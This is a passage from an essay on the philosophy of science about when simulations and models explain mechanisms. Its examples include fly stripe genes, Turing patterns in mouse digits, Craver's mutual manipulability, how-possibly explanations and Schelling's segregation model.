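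Five stretches of DNA produce the seven stripes. If one set of reactions acting everywhere made the stripes, we would have no reason to expect a piece of DNA that makes only stripe 2. Several local rules produced the even spacing that had suggested a uniform one.

Altering the stripe 2 element had the expected effect, but the effect was smaller in more realistic conditions. Disabling three binding sites for Giant in the small isolated element made the stripe expand far forward. *Unified bursting strategies in ectopic and endogenous even-skipped expression patterns* (2024) reports that disabling the same sites in the complete element kept the gene active between stripes 1 and 2 for 30 to 35 minutes, compared with about 20 in normal embryos, before it switched off there. The surrounding DNA apparently makes up for some of the damage.

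Fischer, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Compensatory action of different types of cis-regulatory elements*, deleted the stripe 2 element from the fly's own DNA. Stripe 2 was missing at first, but it recovered enough for the embryos to develop into fertile adults. Fewer of these flies survived than normal flies, particularly when they were also stressed by temperature or other mutations. The gene has another element that acts later on all seven stripes and can apparently restore the missing one.

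Although this later element applies a single rule to the whole pattern, it responds to proteins that are already in stripes, so it maintains and repairs a pattern more than it creates one. It is still uncertain how much each type of element contributes. In a related gene, *fushi tarazu*, Fischer and colleagues removed both of the elements that act on all seven stripes. Many of the stripes still appeared, but the mutants died with segments missing.

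An experimenter who deleted the stripe 2 element and looked only at adult flies would probably have concluded that it did nothing. A part can belong to a mechanism even if the system has a backup for it.

### Mouse digits

Turing's idea has more support for digits. Cells in the early limb of a mouse form alternating bands, which become the digits and the gaps between them. One explanation was that a chemical gradient across the limb sets each digit's position, somewhat as Bicoid helps to position stripe 2. The other, which follows Turing, was that the digits space themselves.

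In 2012, Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues tested this in mice that lacked the gene *Gli3*, which already have extra digits. They removed more and more of the *Hox* genes that are active in the developing hand. The mice grew more digits, up to 14, and the digits were thinner and closer together, but the hand did not get wider. Reducing the wavelength in a simulation of a Turing mechanism had the same effect. Some of the digits also forked, as in simulations where the spacing failed to increase towards the fingertips.

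This is good evidence that *Hox* genes affect the spacing of a repeating pattern. The result would be hard to explain if each digit had its own coordinates. But the experiment did not identify the activator or the inhibitor, as James Sharpe, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *The secret code ruling body formation* (2014), from his institute, the CRG in Barcelona. There is also some doubt about how the pattern starts. *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development*, a 2024 review, cites a re-evaluation of the mutant limbs that suggested digits begin as spots and become stripes as the limb grows.

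Two years later, Raspopovic, Marcon and colleagues, in *Digit patterning is controlled by a Bmp-Sox9-Wnt Turing network*, proposed a specific gene and proteins as the parts of the mechanism. *Sox9* is a gene that marks future cartilage. Bmp and Wnt are signalling proteins that pass between cells, and earlier work had shown that Bmp increases *Sox9* activity and Wnt reduces it. The researchers tried every arrangement of the three that kept those two effects and looked for the simplest one that matched the limb.

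*Self-organization in the limb* (Cooper, 2015) explains how the chosen network works. Where *Sox9* is slightly more active, it suppresses Wnt, which lets *Sox9* become more active still. But *Sox9* also reduces the production of Bmp, which it depends on, and this prevents it from spreading everywhere. *Sox9* ends up high in the digits, while Wnt activity and Bmp production are high in the gaps. The simulated limb develops five digits.

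The researchers also tested the network in cultures of limb cells with beads soaked in Bmp or Wnt. *LimbNET*, a simulation platform described in 2025, reproduces their results. *Sox9* increases near a Bmp bead, while near a Wnt bead it decreases, then increases further away. The effects close to the beads are weak evidence for the network, because the modellers had built them in. The increase further from the Wnt bead is more interesting, because it depends on how the network's parts interact.

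One weak point is the model's assumption that Bmp diffuses faster than Wnt, which Cooper notes is based on measurements in other developing tissues. She also points out that several earlier Turing models simulated the digits with different activators and inhibitors. For example, *Digit patterning during limb development as a result of the BMP-receptor interaction* (Badugu, Kraemer and colleagues, 2013) proposed a network based on Bmp and its receptor. There has even been a mechanical model of digit formation.

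The 2014 model also did not address the order in which digits appear. One proposed order is 4, 2, 5, 3, 1. Cooper suggests, as an idea for further work, that growth could move digits 2 and 4 apart until there is room for digit 3.

### Erasing the digits and letting them return

In *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth* (2025), Malkmus, Morabito and colleagues injected pregnant mice with a drug that stops cells from releasing Wnt. Wnt activity in the embryos' limbs fell within six hours and recovered within about a day. While it was low, *Sox9* activity expanded and no gaps appeared. The alternating pattern returned when Wnt activity recovered.

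The drug had also slowed cell division, so the hands were smaller. In the 31 cases examined, 52 per cent had three digits, 39 per cent had four, and the rest had one or two. The spacing between digits was close to normal. A fixed wavelength would produce this result, since a smaller hand has room for fewer waves. If the digits took their positions from coordinates that shrank with the hand, one would expect five thin digits.

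The result fits Turing's idea well, but the 2014 model could also have been consistent with the opposite result. In that model, *Hox* genes and the signal Fgf can adjust the width of the digits to the size of the limb, so that both large and small limbs form five digits. Malkmus and colleagues reply that *Hox* activity had recovered, so the spacing was normal even though the limb was not. This explanation is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had proposed it before seeing the limbs.

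The drug was not very specific either. It reduced three other signals (Bmp, Fgf and sonic hedgehog) as well as Wnt. When the researchers gave it a day later, some digits curved or forked for a while, but 18 of 19 limbs ended up with five.

Malkmus and colleagues also added newly identified components to the network and found that versions with three to six components could all form Turing patterns in simulations. Some of the links are still hypothetical. Digits probably space themselves, and Wnt is probably involved, but the complete network is still only a possible mechanism.

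### Zebrafish stripes that grow back differently

Zebrafish have dark stripes separated by yellow ones. In 2007, Motoomi Yamaguchi, Eiichi Yoshimoto and Shigeru Kondo destroyed the pigment cells in patches of skin with a laser and watched the pattern regrow. The new pattern differed depending on which area they had cleared, whereas a hidden template in the skin should have restored the original stripes. Malkmus and colleagues say curved stripes and loops are common when a Turing pattern reorganises after a disturbance.

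The experiment supports self-organisation more clearly than it supports Turing's chemistry. Researchers later found that pigment cells influence one another partly by touching and partly through long, thin projections, and that a third, silvery type of cell also helps form the stripes. Turing's equations can still describe such a system approximately, because they require a short-range effect and a long-range one. But if the long-range effect travels along a projection, it is not carried by a diffusing chemical, as he proposed.

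### What each kind of evidence adds

*Detecting the parts independently* rules out mechanisms whose parts do not exist. Craver imagines a model made of Swiss cheese that reproduces the nerve impulse. He says it would be impressive, but no reputable journal would publish it as an explanation, because nerve cells are not made of cheese. Bmp, Sox9 and Wnt have been detected independently, as ion channels eventually were.

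Knowing the parts of a mechanism doesn't show how they affect each other. Three proteins have nine possible links, counting each protein's effect on itself. If each link can be an increase, a decrease or no effect, there are 3^9 = 19,683 possible networks. Fixing the two known links reduces this to 3^7 = 2,187. Most of these networks would not produce stripes, but more than one might.

*Measured parameters* make a fit harder to achieve because the modeller can't choose values to match the pattern. Suppose the relevant molecule diffuses at 1 square micrometre per second and lasts about 10,000 seconds. It then typically travels about √10,000 = 100 micrometres. If the digits were several millimetres apart, this molecule would be a poor candidate for setting their spacing.

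For limbs, most of these numbers are still missing. In *Development of whole-limb skeletal patterning*, Ben Tahar, Comellas and colleagues (2026) simulated the limbs of mice and axolotls, a type of salamander, from the upper arm to the digits. They could measure growth from images, but they note that reaction and diffusion speeds are far harder to measure. Their simulated reactions in the axolotl took from about 0.1 to 3 days. With diffusion unchanged, a 30-fold range in reaction speed can alter the spacing by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. The simulations show that one type of model can produce a whole limb, but they are not strong evidence for the chemistry the model assumes.

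*Interventions* are most useful when someone has predicted the result and rival explanations predict something else. They can target a process as well as a molecule. *Self-organized BMP signaling dynamics underlie the development and evolution of digit segmentation* (2024) discusses an experiment on the joints within a digit, which also form at regular intervals. Inserting a foil barrier into the developing digit changed the proportions of its bones. This suggests something has to diffuse along the digit for the joints to form in the right places, though the foil might also have disturbed the tissue in other ways.

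Testing a model's predictions on data not used to build it protects against overfitting. In *Rearrangements of 2.5 Kilobases of Noncoding DNA from the Drosophila even-skipped Locus* (2013), researchers rearranged the DNA around the elements for stripes 2 and 3, which changed the gene's activity more than tenfold in some places. They fitted a model of how proteins bind to DNA and affect one another there. The fitted model then correctly predicted the activity patterns produced by elements from other fly genes, which a model that had only memorised the stripes of *even-skipped* could not have done.

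Finally, evidence can *exclude rivals*, including rivals of a completely different type. Labyrinths of ridges are a typical Turing pattern, but *Exacerbated sonic hedgehog signalling promotes a transition from chemical pre-patterning* (2025) describes chicken embryos in which they apparently came from buckling, which a comparison of chemical models alone would have missed. The researchers overstimulated the sonic hedgehog pathway, which made the outer skin of the feet grow faster and become stiffer. The usual Turing-like pattern of scales disappeared, and the skin folded into a labyrinth. A purely mechanical simulation and a two-layered sheet of silicone rubber folded in the same way.

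There is no agreed amount of evidence that makes a mechanism "proven". The account of how stripe 2 first appears comes close to proof, because experimenters have identified the DNA and the proteins, altered them and made successful predictions. For the digits, the evidence for self-organised spacing is strong, and the evidence for one particular network is moderate.

### Mutual manipulability

These kinds of evidence help show that a mechanism is real. Telling which things are parts of it is a separate problem. A nerve cell contains DNA and a nucleus, but Craver does not count them among the parts that give the impulse its shape.

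Carl Craver proposes a pair of experiments, an idea he later called *mutual manipulability*. The experimenter changes a part to see whether the whole behaves differently, then changes the behaviour of the whole to see whether the part changes. For example, blocking a neuron's sodium channels prevents the nerve impulse, and injecting current to set off an impulse changes the channels' conductance. Together, these results give good reason to think that the channels are part of the mechanism.

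A failed experiment is less informative than a successful one. The flies without a stripe 2 element still grew into adults, so anyone who did not look at early embryos would have concluded that the first experiment had failed.

The test may also count background conditions as parts of a mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that blood flow in the brain increases when people do a mental task, and that this alone does not make blood flow part of the explanation of how they do it. But cutting off the blood supply stops them from doing it, so blood flow seems to pass both halves of the test, even though many people would call it a background condition. A better experiment would prevent only the increase in blood flow and measure whether performance suffered.

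In 2016, Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a deeper objection, that the test is incoherent. A nerve impulse consists of what the channels, ions and voltages do. Changing the impulse already means changing some of these parts, so nobody can change the impulse first and let the change travel down to the channels. But Woodward's conditions require an intervention to produce its effect only through the thing it is supposed to change. Baumgartner and Gebharter call interventions on a whole *fat-handed* because they change the whole and its parts together.

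The zebrafish experiment shows the difficulty. Destroying that piece of stripe is the same act as destroying its pigment cells, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two the laser acted on.

Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini later suggested using this inseparability as the evidence. If experimenters keep failing to change the whole without changing a certain part, the best explanation may be that the part helps make up the whole.

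Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 with a revised test. They kept the experiments but described them differently. An experimenter who injects current changes the *input* to the mechanism and observes the effect on the channels. An experimenter who blocks the channels changes a part of the mechanism and observes the effect on the *output*. Neither has to intervene on the mechanism as a whole. Together, the experiments indicate that the channels lie causally between the input and the output, which makes them parts of the mechanism.

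This reply seems right for the nerve impulse, and it is closer to what physiologists do. It fits Turing patterns less well, because they can start from random fluctuations and may have no particular input to change. In that case, experimenters have to disturb the process while it is running, as Malkmus and colleagues did.

Both versions also need a mechanism that still operates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes explaining how something works from explaining how it came about. For example, removing an adult mouse's digit does not affect the Wnt that helped form it months earlier.

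### When nobody can intervene

Nobody can intervene on the households of Long House Valley either, but some of the other kinds of evidence are still available.

Researchers could start by measuring the values they would otherwise adjust to fit the population record. They might estimate adult lifespans from skeletons, and harvests from trial plots of traditional maize. If they fixed these values before running the simulation, a match with the record would be stronger evidence. They could also run the model with the same rules and settings on another valley where archaeologists have counted the houses.

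Natural events can sometimes stand in for interventions. A drought is a better substitute than a war, because households did not cause droughts but their hunger might have helped to start a war. After a crop failure in one part of the valley, families should have settled close by if they took the nearest plot, but might have moved further if they wanted the best soil. A drought is still a fat-handed intervention, because it affects drinking water and disease as well as maize. Archaeologists would also have to date houses precisely enough to tell who moved when.

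By-products can help to exclude rival mechanisms. In 1980, Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites, so they proposed that an asteroid had struck. A nearby exploding star might also have supplied the iridium, but it should have left a form of plutonium too, and they found none. Geologists later identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico. This is excellent evidence that an asteroid struck, but showing that it killed the dinosaurs requires further evidence about what happened to the climate and the food supply.

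Another approach is to experiment on living relatives. Biologists can't alter Wnt in the extinct fish whose fins evolved into limbs, but they have studied the Bmp, Sox9 and Wnt network in the fins of living catsharks. *The evolutionary origin of digit patterning* (2017) reports that the network is integral to cartilage formation there too. The review also notes that the two Turing-type mechanisms it discusses were based on one mammal, one bird and one shark, which makes it hard to generalise.

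Archaeologists can similarly study the modern Pueblo peoples to learn about the Anasazi, but this evidence is probably weaker than what catsharks provide about extinct fish. Farming customs can change within a few generations, whereas vertebrates have kept much the same signalling proteins for hundreds of millions of years.

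## What is a possible mechanism worth if it is never confirmed?

Nobody can watch an Anasazi family choose a field, so the household rules for Long House Valley may remain only a possible mechanism. Most philosophers of science would call such an account unfinished. William Dray, who introduced the idea of explaining how something could have happened, thought such explanations could be complete.

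### Dray's ladder and Brandon's checklist

In 1957, Dray wrote about explanation in history and argued against Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and earlier conditions, which shows that it had to happen. Dray replied that people often want to know how an event was possible. One of his examples is a radio commentary on a baseball game in which a fielder catches a ball twenty feet up a fence. Listeners can't see how he did it until they hear about a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. The ladder explains how he could reach the ball, but it didn't make the catch inevitable, since he could have dropped it.

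Pearson's *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (2018) quotes Dray's view that how-possibly explanations "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened". Dray treats "how could it?" and "why did it have to?" as different questions, so a good answer to one is not a partial answer to the other.

Robert Brandon took the opposite view in 1990, in a book on evolution. He listed the evidence that a biologist would ideally have before claiming that a trait is an adaptation:

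- that natural selection acted on the trait
- an ecological reason why it did
- that the trait is heritable
- how the population was divided and how much its parts interbred
- which form of the trait came first

A biologist with only some of this evidence can say how the trait might have evolved. As more evidence comes in, the same account gradually becomes an explanation of how it did evolve. Carl Craver similarly denies that how-possibly models are adequate explanations. Alexander Rosenberg added that after hearing how something could have happened, it makes sense to ask why it had to, but nobody who knows why it had to happen goes on to ask how it could have.

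Rosenberg's argument shows that the second answer contains more than the first, but it doesn't show that the first was defective, because people can ask further questions after almost any explanation.

A more serious limitation of the baseball example is that the ladder was really there and the fielder really climbed it. If the commentator had said only that there might have been a ladder, listeners could reasonably have complained. Dray's example therefore supports explanations that cite a fact and leave out the rest of the story, but it gives much less support to a simulated rule that nobody has evidence for.

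Later philosophers have tried to say which how-possibly explanations are complete. Patrick Forber argued in 2010 that some formal models in biology are complete because their only purpose is to show that an outcome is consistent with a stated set of assumptions. He contrasted them with speculation about a particular population, which uses facts about that population and can still be tested. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, doubts that these are two separate kinds, since a model can contain any amount of information about a particular case.

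Pearson proposes that a possible mechanism can fully answer a question about strategy. The nineteenth-century biologist Wilhelm His built simple physical models of developing animals. According to Pearson, these models could show that a type of explanation suited embryos even if the details were wrong. He compares this with an investor who sensibly chooses a risky strategy and then picks the wrong shares. The comparison is fair for a new field, but an investor whose risky choices failed for forty years would begin to doubt the strategy itself.

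### Schelling's line of seventy

The best-known possible mechanism in social science is probably the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. He had noticed that every Chicago neighbourhood that was racially mixed in 1940 was entirely non-white ten years later, and he wanted to know what individual choices alone could produce.

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, began with 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line, each standing for a person. These are the rules:

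1. A person's neighbours are the four nearest people on each side (fewer near the ends).
2. Everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be of their own kind.
3. Going from left to right, each discontented person moves to the nearest place that meets this demand, and the others shuffle along to make room.
4. Anyone who becomes discontented because of these moves gets a turn in the next round.

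At the start, 26 people were discontented. After one round eight others were, and after two rounds nobody was. The line now consisted of six blocks, with 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 people. (These add up to 36 stars and 34 zeros, so Schelling seems to have turned a zero into a star by accident, but it makes no difference to the result.)

We can work out how segregated the line is from the boundaries between blocks. Across each boundary, one unlike pair stands side by side, two pairs are two places apart, three pairs are three apart and four pairs are four apart. That makes ten pairs, or 20 unlike neighbours, since each person in a pair counts the other. Five boundaries give 100 unlike neighbours out of 540, so 81.5 per cent of neighbours are alike. Thirty of the seventy people have no unlike neighbours.

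Nobody had asked for more than half of their neighbours to be like them. Blocks of five would have satisfied everyone, and by the same calculation only 52 per cent of neighbours would then have been alike. A line that alternated between stars and zeros would also have worked. Moves tend to break up a mixed line even when it could meet everyone's demands. When a star leaves a place full of zeros, the stars still there are more outnumbered, and the place where it settles becomes more attractive to other stars.

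Schelling got a similar result on a board of 13 by 16 squares with 138 people, divided into zeros and stars, whose neighbours were the people on the surrounding squares. At first, an average of 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours were zeros, and 46 per cent of a star's neighbours were stars. After he moved the discontented people by hand, those averages rose to about 83 and 80 per cent.

### What the model refutes

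Till Grüne-Yanoff, who criticised the Anasazi model for its unsupported rules, argues that a credible model can reduce our confidence that something is necessary or impossible, even if the model does not resemble any particular place. For example, many people would once have said that a city can't be strongly segregated unless its residents are strongly prejudiced. One counterexample is enough to refute this claim, because it is a claim of necessity.

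The mechanism has to be credible because coins on a board directly refute only a claim about coins. To refute the claim about cities, we also have to believe that people could behave roughly like the coins. It is easy to believe that some people would move to avoid being outnumbered. It would be much harder to believe that people could behave like Epstein's blindfolded villagers, so a simulation of them would refute nothing of interest.

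Learning that a mechanism is possible can also change what we should infer from a real city. Suppose someone thinks prejudice in a city is equally likely to be strong or mild, and expects segregation with probability 0.9 if it is strong and 0.05 if it is mild. If the city turns out to be segregated, they should be 95 per cent confident that prejudice there is strong. If, after studying Schelling's model, they raise the 0.05 to 0.6, their confidence should fall to 60 per cent. It falls even though they have learned nothing new about the city, because segregation is now weaker evidence of what its residents want.

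This result needs no confirmation from any city, and Dray's view seems right here. The outcome seemed impossible because of a mistake about how individual choices add up. The model corrects that mistake, and the correction is a fact, like the ladder.

Schelling's model doesn't show that mild preferences segregated Chicago or anywhere else. He deliberately left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and said that his own subject might rank third, after those two, in its importance for civil rights and social equity. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation arose in America. That historical claim needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

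### Measuring what people want

Researchers can at least check whether people have the preferences that the model requires. William Clark's *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991) compared surveys with Schelling's assumptions. According to Bruch and Mare's *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), Clark argued that the measured preferences looked similar to those Schelling assumed, but took for granted that people have a sharp threshold at which they move.

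In the surveys that Bruch and Mare review, most white respondents would not accept a neighbourhood more than 20 per cent Black, while most Black respondents preferred one that was at least half Black. These answers make it more plausible that preferences contribute to segregation. But white respondents' preferences are stronger than those of Schelling's stars and zeros, so the surveys give less support to the idea that *mild* preferences are responsible.

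Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, report a Los Angeles survey that asked people to fill in an ideal neighbourhood around their own house. Each group wanted a different mixture, and the share who wanted at least three of the eight adjacent households to be from their own group was 60 per cent among Black respondents, 66 among Hispanic, 72 among white and 75 among Asian.

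Clark and Fossett also point out that a small minority can't live in evenly mixed neighbourhoods unless the city is segregated. Suppose 100 of a city's 1,000 households are Black, the rest are white, and every Black household lives in an area that is half Black and half white. Those areas contain 100 white households, so the other 800 live in all-white areas. Sociologists often measure segregation by the *index of dissimilarity*, the share of one group that would have to move to be spread across the city like the other. It ranges from 0 in a fully mixed city to 1 in a completely segregated one. Here it is 800/900, or 0.89, even though every Black household lives in an evenly mixed area.

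That calculation shows that a preference for an even mixture can be incompatible with an evenly mixed city, but it doesn't show how anyone came to live where they do.

### Does segregation require a threshold?

The people in Schelling's model are equally content whether half or all of their neighbours are like them, but very unhappy if the share falls just below half. Bruch and Mare asked whether the result depends on this sharp threshold. They simulated a city with 250,000 dwellings, 15 per cent of them vacant, and concluded that high segregation occurs only when people have thresholds. If people responded gradually to changes in a neighbourhood's racial mix, as surveys suggested they did, preferences alone would not segregate the city.

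In their model, the chance that a person moves to dwelling j is

P(j) = e^(βF(x_j)) / Σ e^(βF(x_k))

with the sum taken over all the available dwellings k. Here x is the share of neighbours from the person's own group, F(x) is how desirable that share is, and β is how strongly desirability affects the choice. With a threshold, F is 1 when x is at least one half and 0 otherwise. With a gradual response, F(x) = x. When β = 0, people choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the most desirable dwelling.

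van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, tried to reproduce the results and could not. They wrote the program twice, using different programmers and languages, and got the same answer both times. A gradual response prevented segregation only when β was very low. The published comparison had used β = 1. If half the vacancies are above the threshold and half below, a person with β = 1 moves to a place they dislike with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. Van de Rijt and colleagues compare this to choosing a home by throwing darts at a map.

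A version with just two neighbourhoods shows why β matters. Let m be the share of white people who live in the first neighbourhood, and suppose that an equal share of Black people live in the second. If everyone responds gradually and chooses again at each step, the next value of m is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(2m − 1)))

Starting from complete segregation, the model gives:

| Step | m when β = 1 | m when β = 3 |
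|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

Near an even mixture, each step multiplies any imbalance by β/2. The imbalance shrinks if β is below 2 and grows if it is above 2, so with β = 3 even a mixed city would become segregated.

In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare acknowledged an error in the code for their 2006 article, which had by then won three prizes. They accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation, but still argued that thresholds matter, because at low values of β a threshold produces more segregation than a gradual response. When they ran their simulations for longer, they also found that at high values of β both kinds of preference eventually lead to the same high level of segregation.

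Their original conclusion, that segregation requires thresholds, was a claim of necessity. Van de Rijt and colleagues refuted it with a counterexample, much as Schelling had refuted the claim about prejudice. Simulations are better at refuting such claims than at establishing them, because the modeller can't try every alternative. The error also shows that someone has to check even the modest claim that a rule can produce a pattern. Someone could have found this mistake by writing a second program, without any data from a real city.

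The two teams still disagreed about people who like diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues simulated a population that likes an even mixture best but slightly prefers being in the majority to being in the minority. Its members score a neighbourhood with 60 per cent of their own group at 0.85 and one with 40 per cent at 0.80. This population also becomes segregated when β is high enough.

Bruch and Mare object that the simulated people are fully satisfied only by an exact 50–50 mixture, so a single arrival makes them less satisfied. Black respondents in Detroit were much more flexible, and at least 85 per cent were willing to live in neighbourhoods anywhere from 29 to 86 per cent white. When Bruch and Mare gave everyone in the simulation these respondents' preferences, the index of dissimilarity was only about 0.1, but it was very high when everyone had the white respondents' preferences. This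 is good evidence that the details of people's preferences matter, and it makes the pessimistic result about diversity less relevant to Detroit.

### Discrimination and housing policy

Even a simulation with perfectly measured preferences would not show that those preferences produced a city's segregation, because other causes could have produced it too. In Chicago in the 1940s, many property deeds had covenants barring Black buyers and tenants, which were enforceable until a Supreme Court ruling in 1948. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, generally refused to insure mortgages in or near Black neighbourhoods. If Black families were arriving in large numbers and could live in only a few districts, those districts would have filled with Black residents whether or not anyone had a tipping point. The history that prompted Schelling's model therefore does little to support it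 over this rival explanation.

Clark and Fossett accept that nobody can easily separate the effects of preferences and discrimination in real cities, since researchers can't run the necessary experiments. They argue instead that preferences *could* sustain segregation without discrimination. The distinction matters in practice because governments can prosecute a landlord who turns away Black tenants, but not a family that would rather live elsewhere.

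The two causes also affect each other. Clark and Fossett mention that people may prefer their own group partly because they expect hostility from others, but argue that the source of a preference makes no difference to the segregation it produces. That is true inside the simulation. But if a Black family avoids a white district because its last Black residents had their windows broken, a survey would record the family's choice as a preference even though it resulted from intimidation. Reducing the intimidation might then change the preference, and a model that treats preferences as fixed would miss this.

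House prices may help to distinguish between possible causes of segregation. In a model by Junfu Zhang that Clark and Fossett describe, white people slightly prefer white neighbours and Black people have no preference. The city still becomes segregated, and white households pay more for housing. If white residents instead keep Black families out by force or law, Black families should pay more, because they compete for fewer homes. In 1999, the economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor used prices and attitudes to distinguish between these causes. They attributed mid-20th-century segregation mainly to organised exclusion, but found that by 1990 white households were paying more to live in mostly white areas. If they are right, the same pattern had different main causes at different times.

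The evidence on tipping is mixed. Clark and Fossett report that neighbourhoods which become 20 to 30 per cent minority often go on to become mostly minority. But in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009), Easterly found in census data from 1970 to 2000 that white residents left mostly white neighbourhoods faster than mixed ones. If mixed neighbourhoods were past their tipping point, one would expect white residents to leave those faster. This counts against tipping as an account of American cities in those decades, but it does not restore the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice.

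### Tiger bush

How precisely someone describes a mechanism can also affect whether it counts as possible or actual. In dry regions such as south-west Niger, bands of vegetation alternate with bare ground in a pattern called *tiger bush*. The bands form with many kinds of plants and soils, and local differences in the ground or its shape don't determine their positions.

Ecologists have several candidate models. In some, which are like Turing's, plants help their close neighbours and compete with more distant ones. In others, called *differential flow* models, the bands form because water moves across the ground while the plants stay in place. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, notes that simulations like these can look very similar to the real vegetation, so their appearance is little help in choosing between them.

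She argues that an abstract description is easier to establish as the actual mechanism than a detailed one, and probability theory supports this. Suppose three detailed mechanisms have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, only one can be right, and all involve a feedback between plants and water. None of the three is well established, but the probability that some such feedback makes the bands is at least 0.95. Mouse digits are a similar case, because a network probably sets their spacing but its details are uncertain.

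Bokulich presents this as a disagreement with Craver, because she reads him as making the how-actually label depend partly on detail. The disagreement is smaller if one separates his two scales, support and completeness, because an abstract account of tiger bush can be well supported and still incomplete.

A more abstract description supports fewer predictions, though. Someone who knows only that plants and water interact can predict that bands may form without a template, but not what would happen if a farmer levelled the slope or planted a species with longer roots. Abstraction also helps only when the candidate mechanisms have something informative in common, and the rival accounts of segregation don't. We would learn little more from a description broad enough to cover family preferences, racial covenants and mortgage rules than that something separated people.

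### Possible in what sense?

In recent work on what kind of possibility a model establishes, Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish *epistemic* possibility, which depends on what we know, from *objective* possibility, which depends on what could happen in the world. Suppose a tossed coin is hidden under a hand. As far as anyone can tell, it may have landed heads. If the hand is lifted and the coin shows tails, heads is no longer an epistemic possibility, but it is still an objective one, because the coin could have landed that way.

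When nobody can test a simulation, showing that its mechanism is epistemically possible is very different from showing that it is objectively possible. A rule for Anasazi households remains epistemically possible as long as no evidence excludes it, which may only reflect how little evidence there is. To show that the rule is objectively possible, researchers need to know something about what farmers can see, remember and do. Schelling's refutation depends on objective possibility, so it would still hold if Chicago were proven to have become segregated for other reasons.

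In the 2025 collection *Modeling the Possible*, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues complain that philosophers have mostly treated how-possibly models as steps towards how-actually explanations. Some models explore what could happen or exist but never has, so there is no actual case to confirm. They also cite the sceptic John Norton, who thinks scientists should call an unobserved event possible only if the evidence allows it. His condition seems reasonable, and it would rule out many simulations whose only support is that they run.

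Showing that something is possible may not explain how it is possible. *How to Explain How-Possibly* argues that an explanation must also relieve an "imaginative frustration", so that someone who couldn't picture the event now can. The theorem about the odd number of equilibria in an economy shows that at least one exists, but nobody can picture how an economy would reach it. Schelling's coins meet this standard much better, because anyone can move them and watch the blocks form. An untested simulation can meet it too if people can follow its steps, but a rule with square roots nested three deep probably can't. However, a false story can also be easy to imagine, and the paper's requirement that the account be a potential explanation of the real event only partly guards against this.

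Reinhard (2025), in *Elucidating and embedding*, uses cases from research on the origin of life to classify these explanations by what they do. An *elucidating* explanation specifies and demonstrates a process that could have produced the thing under study. An *embedding* explanation shows where that thing fits among a suitably limited range of possibilities. Schelling's line of seventy is an elucidating explanation. The later simulations that varied β and the shape of people's preferences come closer to embedding, because they show which combinations lead to segregation and which do not.

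Given this distinction, a modeller whose simulation can't be tested can still usefully run many plausible rules, including ones that fail, to find what the successful ones have in common. The different calibrations of the Anasazi model, for example, agreed about the harvests. Such agreement is only as informative as the range of rules tried, and the error about thresholds shows how easily a modeller can mistake the rules they tried for all the possible rules.

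Philosophers still disagree about whether an unconfirmed mechanism provides understanding of the real event. *Understanding and how-possibly explanations* (2025) argues that the two sides are closer than they think, since someone can hold that only correct explanations provide understanding and still accept that possible ones improve it. Schelling's model supports this compromise. A historian who knows it understands segregation better than one who assumes that only widespread bigotry can divide a city, but still needs archival evidence to find out what divided Chicago.

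## Can a model explain a pattern without describing its mechanism?

A historian needs archives to explain what divided Chicago, because the question concerns one city. Other patterns appear in so many unrelated systems that it would be odd if each case needed its own explanation. People's heights, astronomers' errors and the totals of many dice all roughly follow the bell curve, and nobody thinks they share a mechanism. Such cases are the basis of the most serious challenge to Craver's account. If many mechanisms produce the same pattern, the explanation may be the reason their differences don't matter, and a model could provide that reason without describing any one mechanism.

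### Different dice, the same curve

A fair die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6, so a graph of its results is flat. With two dice, six of the 36 combinations add up to 7 and only one adds up to 2. With three dice, 27 of the 216 combinations add up to 10 and only one adds up to 3. Middle totals are more common because more combinations produce them.

A die with a 1 on three faces and a 6 on the other three can never show a middling number. But ten of these dice can land in 1,024 equally likely sequences of 1s and 6s, of which 252 add up to 35 and only one adds up to 60. With a hundred dice, whether ordinary or of this kind, the average total is 350. The totals of the 1-and-6 dice are more spread out, but their distribution has almost the same shape. For both kinds, between 86 and 87 per cent of totals fall within one and a half standard deviations (the usual measure of spread)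 of the average, compared with 86.6 per cent for the bell curve.

Even lopsided dice end up with this shape. Suppose that five faces show 1 and the sixth shows 6. Statisticians measure lopsidedness by *skewness*, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. When n independent dice are added together, the average cubed deviation becomes n times as large. The standard deviation becomes √n times as large, so its cube grows by n^(3/2). The skewness of the total is therefore

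skewness of one die / √n

The skewness is 1.79 for this die, 0.18 for a hundred dice and 0.018 for ten thousand. Other traces of the original shape also fade, leaving only the mean and the spread.

The theorem behind this, the central limit theorem, requires that no single die dominate the total and that the dice be more or less independent. If one of the hundred had faces marked 0 and 1,000, the totals would form two humps. If all hundred fair dice always landed the same way up, the graph would be as flat as for one die. Craver takes from Woodward the test that an explanation should show what would happen if things were different. The theorem meets this test without describing how a die tumbles.

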